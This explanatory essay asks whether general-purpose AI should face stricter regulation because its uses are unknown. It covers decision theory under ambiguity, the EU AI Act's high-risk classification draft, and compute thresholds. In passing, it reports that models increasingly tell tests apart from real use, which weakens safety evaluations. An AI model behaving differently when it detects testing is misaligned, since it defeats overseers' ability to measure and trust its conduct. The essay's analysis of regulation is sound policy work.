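# Should general-purpose AI be regulated as riskier because its uses are unknown?

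## General-purpose AI, risk tiers and three kinds of uncertainty

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems by the harm they could do and attach heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. To do this, a regulator has to know what people will use a system for, and with many AI products nobody knows. A company that sells a chatbot cannot predict whether a given customer will use it to plan a holiday, rank job applicants or look for weak points in a hospital's computer network. The question is whether this lack of knowledge is itself a good reason to put such a product in a stricter legal category.

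A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and companies can build into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a product, such as a chatbot, that runs on such a model and that its maker offers for many purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts language systems, image and video generators, robot controllers and AI agents as general-purpose AI. It also includes programs that predict the structure of biological molecules, since researchers can adapt them to several tasks.

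General-purpose AI gets its generality from its training, which *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with the older way of building AI. The developer of a task-specific system, such as one that predicts whether borrowers will repay, trains it to reproduce the known results of past cases. The developer of a general-purpose language model hides words in a vast body of text and trains the model to fill them in. The model thereby forms an internal representation of language, which it can use for tasks that nobody trained it on. Another company can adapt the finished model to its own task without knowing how the developer made it, and the developer need not know what that task is.

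A risk tier is a class of systems that carry the same legal duties. Two tiers are enough to state the problem: a standard tier and a higher tier with stricter duties, such as an outside audit or a formal assessment of the system's effects. Regulators usually assign tiers by use. In the European Union, for instance, a system is high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component of certain regulated products or if it falls under a listed use, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). This works well for a hiring tool because the regulator knows who could suffer from its mistakes, which law protects those people and what an auditor should measure.

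Each of those steps fails with an open-ended system. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The stories may contain unsuitable material, the legal documents may include invented facts or leak a client's secrets, and the code may have security holes. No single regulatory aim covers all of these risks. The applications share technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, but neither corresponds to any particular harm. Audits also lack a basis, because an auditor needs a task against which to score the system.

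Regulators can wait until somebody puts the model to a particular use and then regulate that use, which is broadly what Wang and colleagues recommend. They can also adopt a default rule that puts a system in the higher tier unless its high-risk uses are excluded. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines address systems that don't clearly exclude such uses. A default rule treats a system as riskier because its uses are unknown. Whether it should depends partly on the kind of uncertainty involved.

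### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

In decision theory, risk is uncertainty where the outcomes and their probabilities are known. The loan tool is an example. Its developer can hold back some past cases, run the tool on them and count the errors, and a second evaluator with the same data will get the same count. The error rate is reliable only to the extent that future borrowers resemble past ones, but within that limit the regulator has reason to trust it.

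Ambiguity is uncertainty where the outcomes can be listed but no single set of probabilities is justified. The usual AI example is help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. The harm can be roughly described, but there is no agreed estimate of its probability, and the available evidence does little to settle one. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND exercise in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. They ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon, or another way to do mass harm with the model. Results from one generation of models are also a weak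 guide to the next, and tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Unawareness is uncertainty in which some outcomes or uses cannot be listed. Carpenter and colleagues think much of the danger from the most capable AI models is of this kind, and they compare it with the regulation of medicines. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what it looks like and how serious it is, and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it and at what dose. An AI regulator has no comparable list of harms to look for. After a chatbot's release, users may discover a new application that leads to a harm nobody had thought to test for. Until someone thinks of that application, the regulator cannot assign it even a very small probability.

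This matters because probabilities have to be divided among the possibilities on a list. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) recounts an example from the economist George Shackle. Four equally good candidates apply for a post, and each gets a probability of one quarter. If four more equally good candidates apply, each probability falls to one eighth, although the original four are no less suitable than before. Shackle wanted a measure of belief that, unlike ordinary probability, could admit a newly imagined possibility without taking anything away from the old ones.

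One kind of uncertainty can turn into another. Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each one would be. A good scenario turns unawareness into ambiguity, and a long record of incidents may turn ambiguity into something close to risk. At release, a general-purpose system usually involves all three kinds: measured error rates on some tasks, disputed odds of some known misuses, and uses nobody has thought of.

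The distinction between risk and other uncertainty is usually attributed to Frank Knight, an economist who wrote about it in 1921, but his claim was narrower than his reputation suggests. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that he called a situation uncertain when neither symmetry nor past frequencies supplied an objective probability, but he still expected people to estimate one and act on it as they would on any other probability. In later terms, he expected them to have a prior, a probability assignment held before new evidence arrives. Leonard Savage formalized this expectation in his 1954 theory of rational choice, which showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a few plausible axioms behaves as if they had a single prior. If regulators should behave this way, ambiguity makes no difference to their choice of tier once they have made an estimate.

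### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) is the best-known challenge to that view. It describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. The player chooses between bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, each paying $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
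|---|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Offered the choice between a bet on red and a bet on black, many people take red. Offered the choice between red or yellow and black or yellow, the same people often take black or yellow. Each choice looks sensible, since each picks the bet with the known chance. But no single prior can explain them together. To prefer red to black, a player with a prior must think

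P(red) > P(black).

To prefer black or yellow to red or yellow, the player must think

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

The yellow terms cancel, which leaves P(black) > P(red), the opposite of the first inequality. This holds whatever the size of the prize or the player's taste for gambling. The pattern also directly violates Savage's axioms. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the yellow payoff should not affect the choice between them.

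Ellsberg argued that people were responding to the quality of their information as well as to the prizes and the likelihoods. He called this ambiguity and said that it depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information. It can be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the evidence conflicts. In the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the player has little reason to favour one value over another. Ellsberg allowed that the player could still weigh the possibilities and make a best estimate of 1/3 for black, the same as for red. The player could then judge how far to trust that estimate. This judgement would not be another probability, because the estimate would already include anything that bore on the likelihoods. One way to turn this into a decision is maxmin, the rule that ranks each option by its lowest expected value over a set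 of priors, and it produces both of the common choices.

Ellsberg offered the urn as a thought experiment. Later experiments mostly support him, though less strongly than the example's fame suggests. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a review of 40 studies that found slightly more than half of subjects averse to ambiguity. Its own experiment, which asked people how strongly they disbelieved each outcome, found the aversion in only 6.4% of them. So the set-up matters a good deal. Machina and Siniscalchi cite several studies in which the aversion shrank substantially when subjects priced each bet separately instead of comparing them side by side.

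Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets, one with a known one-in-three chance of paying and two with unknown chances. On average, the subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity, but they varied widely. A model that allows for ambiguity aversion better described the choices of 42.9% of subjects, while a model with a single set of probabilities better described those of 44.8%. People are more cautious in experiments closer to the regulator's problem of a small chance of a large loss. In the insurance studies that Machina and Siniscalchi survey, professional actuaries and underwriters disliked ambiguity about unlikely losses, but disliked it less as the losses became more likely.

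These figures don't show how a regulator should choose, since half the population could be making a mistake. Ellsberg put more weight on what people did after thinking about the conflict. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, considered the contradiction and stood by their choices.

The usual argument against the common choices comes from Howard Raiffa, who felt drawn to them but distrusted the feeling. If a fair coin toss gives you the bet on red for heads and the bet on black or yellow for tails, your chance of winning is one half, because exactly one of those bets pays whatever colour is drawn. The chance is also one half if heads gives you the bet on black and tails the bet on red or yellow. A person who makes the common choices prefers each bet in the first pair to its rival in the second, yet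 the two coin tosses are worth the same. Machina and Siniscalchi also record K. R. W. Brewer's reply that the argument works only if the player is free to bet on an event or against it. A regulator lacks that freedom, because society loses if misuse of an AI system spreads and nobody offers a bet that pays if it does. This weakens Raiffa's argument against a cautious regulator but doesn't show that the caution is wise.

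### Two systems with the same average

A small example carries the problem over from urns to tiers. All of its numbers are invented. Let p be the probability that a harmful use of a system spreads. In units of overall benefit to society, the two tiers are worth:

- standard tier: 100 − 1000p
- higher tier: 70 − 200p

If no harmful use spreads, society gains 100 units under the standard tier and 70 under the higher one, whose duties delay or discourage good uses. If a harmful use does spread, society loses 1000 units under the standard tier and 200 under the higher one. If p is the probability that a harmful use spreads, the two tiers have equal expected value when 100 − 1000p = 70 − 200p, which gives a break-even probability of 3.75%. The higher tier is better on average only when p is above that figure.

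Suppose one system is a narrow tool with a long record, and its p is known to be 2%. The other is a general-purpose system, and the experts who study it are divided between two models of how people will behave. Under the "limited misuse" model p is 0.5%, and under the "wide misuse" model it is 15.5%. Using its best judgment, the regulator gives the limited model a weight of 90% and the wide model 10%, so the average p is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 2%, the same as for the narrow tool.

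| Case | p | Standard tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | 2% | 80 | 66 |
| General-purpose system, limited misuse (weight 90%) | 0.5% | 95 | 69 |
| General-purpose system, wide misuse (weight 10%) | 15.5% | −55 | 39 |
| General-purpose system, weighted average | 2% | 80 | 66 |

The expected value is 80 for the standard tier and 66 for the higher tier in both cases. Each tier's value falls linearly as p rises, so its average depends only on the average of p, not on how widely p is spread. A regulator who goes by expected value must therefore put both systems in the standard tier. This holds even if the regulator knows that the standard tier would be 94 units worse than the higher one under the wide misuse model, because the calculation already includes that possibility with a weight of one tenth.

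The narrow tool is like the red balls and the general-purpose system is like the black ones. Their best estimates of risk are the same, but the estimate for the general-purpose system has much less evidence behind it. Its risk is ambiguous because the weights of 90% and 10% are themselves poorly founded. If a lottery with exactly those known odds had settled which model was true, the general-purpose system would simply carry a 2% risk. In an experiment with urns, Yoram Halevy found that people who see no difference between such a two-stage lottery and a single lottery with the same overall odds tend not to mind ambiguity either.

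The example has two limits. First, it covers only one decision. If the regulator could change the tier once evidence came in, it could also distinguish the systems by expected value, because there is more to learn about the general-purpose one. Second, in both models the regulator can already name the harm, so the example involves ambiguity but not unawareness.

Within those limits, only a rule that responds to ambiguity can treat the two systems differently. If two systems have the same average estimate of harm, but the regulator knows less about one of them, should that one go into the stricter tier? With the urn, the two bets in each pair have the same expected payoff, so a player who prefers the known chance loses nothing on average. But moving the general-purpose system to the higher tier gives up 14 units of expected value.

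## How current law sorts AI that has no fixed purpose

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already requires regulators to place general-purpose AI in a tier, and they do so without estimating a probability of harm. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the duties for AI systems depend on the risks they pose, while the duties for general-purpose AI models depend on how capable they are. A chatbot and the model inside it can therefore end up in different tiers.

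The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI only by risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added the separate chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

### Purpose for systems, capability for models

The stricter tier for systems is the "high-risk" category in Article 6 of the Act, which a system can enter by two routes. The first is for regulated products and applies only if the product falls under one of the laws in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is for uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

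A use on the Annex III list doesn't always lead to the stricter tier. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that Article 6(3) can exempt a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in human decisions without influencing them, or prepares material for an assessment that a person will make. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

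Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) intends, as shown by its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Two identical programs can thus fall into different tiers if one company sells its copy for sorting job applications and another for sorting recipes. The Act calls uses that a provider could expect but did not intend "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

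The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not depend on a model's purpose. Under Articles 51 to 55, every provider of such a model has some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and informing the companies that build on the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the simple arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can add models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but did not change the article that sets the threshold.

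The main duties of the two stricter tiers differ as follows. The law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists most of the duties for systems.

| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intended purpose | Capability, presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| Main duties | Risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight, conformity assessment, registration in an EU database | Model evaluation with adversarial testing, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
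| Start | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as audits, presuppose a particular use. The duties for models are more about how the company runs itself. A code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance includes a commitment on who inside the company answers for systemic risk, which providers can meet without listing a model's uses. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. Providers must also give the people in those jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

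### Paragraph 12 step by step

A chatbot that its maker offers for any task has no single intended purpose. In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, the Commission proposed how to interpret such a broad purpose under the purpose track.

The assessment begins with the provider's materials. Paragraph 12 covers the instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. This list is slightly wider than the Act's definition of intended purpose, which doesn't mention contracts, terms of service or usage policies. Including them can help a provider, because companies usually forbid particular uses in these documents.

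The Commission will treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, making the system high-risk, if the provider's materials both present it as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions and fail to limit its application consistently or to exclude high-risk uses. This applies even if the provider never mentions hiring or credit scoring.

The draft adds that this will be the case "in particular" where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Most of the legal dispute concerns this awkward sentence. As written, it singles out typical cases of the rule just stated rather than creating a separate rule for every capable system. The provider of a loosely marketed translation tool could argue that nobody would expect courts to use it to weigh evidence. The provider of a leading chatbot could hardly make a similar argument, because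 it is widely known that the chatbot can attempt most of the uses in Annex III. For general-purpose systems, then, the test of feasibility and foreseeability excludes very little, and the outcome depends on the marketing and the exclusions.

Finally, a clause in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning in effect promotes them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. If a disclaimer alone were enough, a company could keep its high-risk customers and avoid the duties by adding one sentence that few of them would read.

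Three hypothetical chatbots show how the steps fit together. The first company advertises its chatbot for every task at work and states no exclusions, so the chatbot is high-risk. The second company forbids the ranking of job applicants in its terms of service, but its website shows a manager using the chatbot to draw up a shortlist, so this chatbot is high-risk too. The third company excludes all the Annex III uses in its contracts, documentation and advertising, and its chatbot seems to fall outside the high-risk category. This is uncertain because the draft refers only to limits that the provider describes and doesn't specify whether the provider must also build technical barriers.

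DLA Piper concludes that the paragraph in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems and may be hard to satisfy. Many providers promote their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, and the firm doubts that an exclusion in the terms of service will protect them.

Paragraph 12 is a default rule that treats a broad offer as an offer of certain known uses, those listed in Annex III. The rule doesn't rest on ambiguity, because it doesn't treat unknown uses as more dangerous than known ones. A harmful use that nobody has thought of can't make a system high-risk until somebody notices it and the Commission adds it to the list, which the Act allows after a yearly review. In the invented example of the two systems, the regulator would put the general-purpose system in the higher tier if its maker sold it for everything and in the standard tier if its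 maker consistently excluded the listed uses. The average p would be 2% either way, unless the exclusions changed how people used the system.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they may still matter a great deal in practice. Jones Day expects the authorities that supervise the market to use them as a benchmark. The Commission itself will usually supervise the best-known chatbots, because the Omnibus gives its AI Office exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. There are exceptions, such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

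The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. They were still a draft in September, when industry was asking for changes, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final text by early December. Paragraph 12 therefore still reads as the Commission wrote it in May, but it could change.

### Does the paragraph replace purpose with capability?

During the consultation, business groups warned that the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Borak, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, 2026). The most detailed objections come from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association of software companies. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA argues that the paragraph turns a test of intended purpose into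 a test of capability. It reasons that a general-purpose system can serve many ends, so some high-risk use is always feasible and foreseeable, and no provider can technically block every such use. On this reading, every general-purpose system is high-risk, and the Act no longer distinguishes between general-purpose and high-risk systems.

BSA overstates what the draft requires. It says the rule covers a provider unless the provider consistently "prevents" every high-risk use, but the draft refers to limiting the system's application or excluding such uses. BSA also wants the Commission to delete the words about feasible and foreseeable uses. The main rule would remain, so a chatbot marketed without limits on its use would still be high-risk. The deletion might hurt some providers, because those words focus the rule on realistic uses.

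BSA has a stronger case when it complains of vagueness. In July, BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asked for examples of contracts and documentation that limit high-risk uses "consistently" enough. The draft's general principles contain none, so a strict authority could read "consistently" as a demand for technical prevention, as BSA fears.

BSA's other argument concerns Article 25(1), which determines when responsibility passes down the supply chain. Another company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. The last case expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. BSA infers that an employer who uses a general chatbot to rank applicants has changed the chatbot's purpose and should be solely responsible. The original provider may not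 control that use or even know about it.

This inference assumes the point in dispute. Article 25(1) transfers responsibility for a repurposed system only if the system was not already high-risk, and under paragraph 12 a chatbot that its maker sold for any use already was. The employer hasn't changed its purpose, because ranking applicants was one of its purposes from the start. But the wording does support BSA in one respect. Mentioning general-purpose systems there would make little sense if all of them were high-risk when they reached the market. Paragraph 12 is therefore compatible with Article 25 only if providers can realistically use its exclusions to avoid high-risk classification.

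The Omnibus adds a detail that partly supports BSA. When responsibility passes to a new provider, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement has legal force under Article 25 regardless of the company's advertising. But it only releases the company from helping the new provider and doesn't determine how the company's own product was originally classified.

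The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) raised a different problem in its July 2026 statement. The Act places reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 uses what is reasonably foreseeable to help decide what the intended purpose includes. A company could therefore struggle to tell whether a given use is misuse or part of the purpose. One answer is that a use is misuse if the maker has properly ruled it out. Ranking applicants would then be misuse of a chatbot whose maker has done so, but part of the purpose of a chatbot with no limits. The draft doesn't spell this out, and DIHK reasonably asks for sample wording, examples of uses that fall inside and outside the purpose, a self-assessment template and a checklist. It also points out that applications evolve after release, so no company can describe them all in advance.

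The legislators did write an explicit capability test into the Omnibus ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Article 6 has no equivalent of this second condition, which suggests that the legislators did not want foreseeable capability alone to make a system high-risk. The ban also shows that a law can cover unintended uses without relying on sales material, because in the second case the provider needs working safeguards to avoid the ban.

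Abel Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, defends the paragraph in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* and calls the industry's reading a straw man. He writes that the paragraph doesn't make every capable model high-risk, and that it lets providers avoid the classification by genuinely limiting high-risk uses. He thinks they can do this, since OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for making bombs and biological weapons. Providers could comply for the high-risk parts of a product or for all of it, or they could build a version that excludes those uses.

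Dantas is right about the wording, but his comparison is weaker than it looks, because a request for help with a weapon is often easy to recognise. A request to compare five CVs can come from an employer, a careers adviser or a student practising for an interview, and only the employer's use clearly falls in the category the Act targets. A filter that stopped the employer would probably stop the others too. The comparison matters less if clear and consistent written exclusions are enough. On that question, Dantas and BSA both go further than the draft by assuming that "limiting" a use means making the system unable to perform it or making it refuse.

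He also wants high-risk duties, which depend on a system's use, to apply alongside systemic-risk duties, which depend on its model's capabilities. He thinks industry treats the systemic-risk duties as a way to avoid the high-risk ones. The Act's structure doesn't make them alternatives, since high-risk duties attach to the system and systemic-risk duties to the model.

CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* summarises the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation. The organisation notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk when deployed, even if the original provider didn't intend it. It asks the Commission to specify when a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, takes over a provider's duties. It also criticises examples that suggest human oversight can remove a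 system from the high-risk category, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that someone should carry high-risk duties when a chatbot ranks job applicants, but they disagree about whether that should be the provider that sold it for general use or the employer who chose to use it for hiring. The provider can test and change the model, while the employer knows what the decision is and whom it affects. Under Article 25, the employer takes on the duties if the provider has genuinely ruled out such uses. Otherwise, the provider keeps them under paragraph 12.

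### The dates after the Omnibus

The argument is about duties that do not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the date the EU adopted it. But the text that the European Parliament and Council (2026) prepared for signature records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, so the May date is probably a mistake. The two institutions signed the law on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, just before the original deadline.

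The delay happened because standards that would help companies comply were not ready. Companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. National authorities were late as well.

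Older products get further relief. A provider that lawfully placed a type of system on the market before a cut-off date can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could matter for chatbots, whose makers update them often. A regulator will have to decide whether a new model under the same product name counts as a significant design change, and DIHK fears that uncertainty about a system's purpose will make this harder to decide.

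The rules for models took effect before those for systems, in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. So in December 2026, the model behind a leading chatbot can already be subject to systemic-risk duties, while the chatbot itself has no high-risk duties under any reading of paragraph 12.

### Triggers that ignore declared use

A law can also sort AI by something other than the developer's stated purpose, such as how many people use it. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT under this law on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk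 rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and has until the end of December to comply.

The company must assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It can't avoid this by excluding uses in its terms of service. Purpose still matters, however, because the Digital Services Act covers only certain kinds of service. The Commission had to classify ChatGPT as a search engine to bring it under the law, and a general-purpose system that didn't resemble a search engine or a platform could have as many users without being covered.

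Reach is a sensible trigger even for a regulator who goes by expected value and gives no extra weight to ambiguity. If each user carries the same small chance of harm, a service with a hundred times as many users does a hundred times as much harm on average. But reach is a poor guide to the risk of rare, severe misuse, since a single attacker could do great damage with a model that hardly anyone else uses. Regulators also can't measure reach until after release.

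The computing power used to train a model is known earlier, because the developer can add it up during training. American state laws set thresholds for it, as the EU does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million have the fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold, and its duties start in January 2027.

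A compute threshold is the closest current law comes to regulating a model more strictly because its uses are unknown. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and a more capable model can do more things that nobody has listed. As Wang and colleagues argue, compute is a poor guide to any particular harm. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve, because newer models below it can match older ones above it. But a developer has to train a smaller model to get under a compute threshold, while it can change a product's intended purpose by rewriting its documents.

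The triggers can overlap. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine also gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of it under the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act are the first point of entry for assessing the AI system in such services. The Commission will therefore begin its review of ChatGPT with documents that OpenAI must produce because of the chatbot's number of users, whatever purpose the company declares.

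## The case for judging open-ended AI by its worst credible uses

No trigger in current law depends on how uncertain a system's risk is, but under the maxmin rule that uncertainty can decide the system's regulatory tier. The regulator lists the probability estimates it finds credible, calculates each tier's expected value under each estimate, and picks the tier whose lowest expected value is highest. For an open-ended AI system, this means choosing the tier as if the worst credible pattern of use were the real one.

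### How maxmin works

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form, and economists usually cite the version they published in 1989. In their account, a person who has too little information to form one prior considers a set of them. An option f then has the value

J(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

Here C is the set of priors, u(f) measures how good the result of f is, and E_P[u(f)] is the expected value of f if the prior P is correct. The person prefers f to g if J(f) is larger than J(g).

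In the two-tier example, a prior is a value of p, the probability that a harmful use spreads. Gilboa and Schmeidler require C to contain every mixture of its members, so if 0.5% and 15.5% are both credible, so is every value between them. These intermediate values don't change the result, because each tier's value falls in a straight line as p rises and is therefore always lowest at the highest p in the range.

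Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret C in two ways. It may be the set of beliefs a person holds in place of a single prior, or the set of probability distributions that could be true in a statistical problem. In the second case, maxmin matches the rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for experimenters without a prior. The difference matters in a dispute over tiers because a company can produce evidence that a distribution is not a real possibility, but that evidence wouldn't answer a regulator whose set only describes its own doubts.

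The rule follows from five axioms. Three are standard: the person can rank all the options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that does at least as well as another in every case ranks at least as high. The other two, uncertainty aversion and certainty independence, distinguish the theory from expected utility.

Uncertainty aversion means that if a person likes two options equally, they like a mixture of them at least as much. In Ellsberg's urn, a player with no reason to favour black over yellow likes those two bets equally, and each wins with a chance somewhere between 0 and 2/3. If a fair coin flip determines which bet the player gets, the chance of winning is exactly 1/3, however many of the 60 balls are black. This mixing, which economists call hedging, removes the ambiguity, so an uncertainty-averse player likes it at least as much as either bet alone.

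Under certainty independence, a person who prefers f to g must keep that preference when the same sure payment replaces the same proportion of each option. A sure payment provides no hedge, so it gives no reason to change the ranking. The usual independence axiom applies the same requirement to mixtures with any third option, including an uncertain one, so it does not allow hedging to change the ranking. Under that axiom, the player could not value the coin toss between black and yellow more highly than the bet on yellow alone. For a regulator, certainty independence means that a benefit society would certainly get under both tiers has no bearing on the choice between them.

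The axioms don't determine how cautious a regulator should be. The set C can contain a single prior and still satisfy all five, and maxmin then gives the same answers as expected value. A regulator who accepts the axioms still has to decide which priors to include in C.

### The two systems under maxmin

Maxmin puts the two systems from the example in different tiers, although their average p is the same.

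| System | Credible values of p | Standard tier, lowest expected value | Higher tier, lowest expected value | Maxmin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | 2% | 80 | 66 | Standard tier |
| General-purpose system | 0.5% to 15.5% | −55 | 39 | Higher tier |

The difference comes entirely from how little the regulator knows about the general-purpose system.

Since a higher p is worse for both tiers, a regulator using maxmin can set p at its highest credible value and ignore the rest. The regulator then chooses the higher tier if that value exceeds the break-even probability of 3.75%. A regulator using expected value compares the average p with the same figure. Because maxmin ignores the weights of 90% and 10%, it would give the same verdict even if the regulator thought the wide misuse model had one chance in a thousand of being right, as long as the model still counted as credible.

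The shortcut works because the two tiers have the same worst case. If the strict duties could themselves cause a disaster, for instance by keeping a security tool from hospitals that need it, the tiers would have different worst cases, and caution could be a reason against both.

### Rawls, Gardiner and the precautionary argument

The best-known philosophical defence of this sort of caution is older than the maxmin formula and concerns a cruder rule, usually spelled maximin, which compares the worst outcomes of the options and ignores probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome is that a harmful use spreads, which leaves society at −900 under the standard tier and −130 under the higher one. Maximin therefore puts the narrow tool in the higher tier as well, even though its 2% risk is known and the standard tier is better on average. Maxmin avoids this mistake because it discards only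 the probabilities that the regulator has grounds to reject.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, uses maximin to support his principles of justice, which he imagines people choosing without knowing what place they will have in society. But he calls maximin "not, in general, a suitable guide" to choices under uncertainty and gives a familiar counterexample. One option pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always picks the second option, even when n is a million and the guarantee is only a millionth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies that a rule can be wrong in most cases and right in a few. If a person needed 1/n to stay alive, the guarantee would be worth more than the gamble.

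Rawls thinks maximin becomes plausible when the chooser has little or no basis for estimating likelihoods, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the rejected options. He adds that people should be especially wary of poorly grounded probabilities when they must justify a fundamental decision to others, as regulators must. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave the missing likelihoods only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two conditions. Not knowing how likely an AI's various uses are is therefore not enough to justify judging it by the worst credible ones.

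In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these features. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who has no idea of the odds and cares little about another $50 has good reason to take the second option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic and compares the principle to buying insurance. He applies it mainly to climate change. The climate is too complex for reliable odds, the damage could be catastrophic, and he considers the cost of cutting emissions large but manageable.

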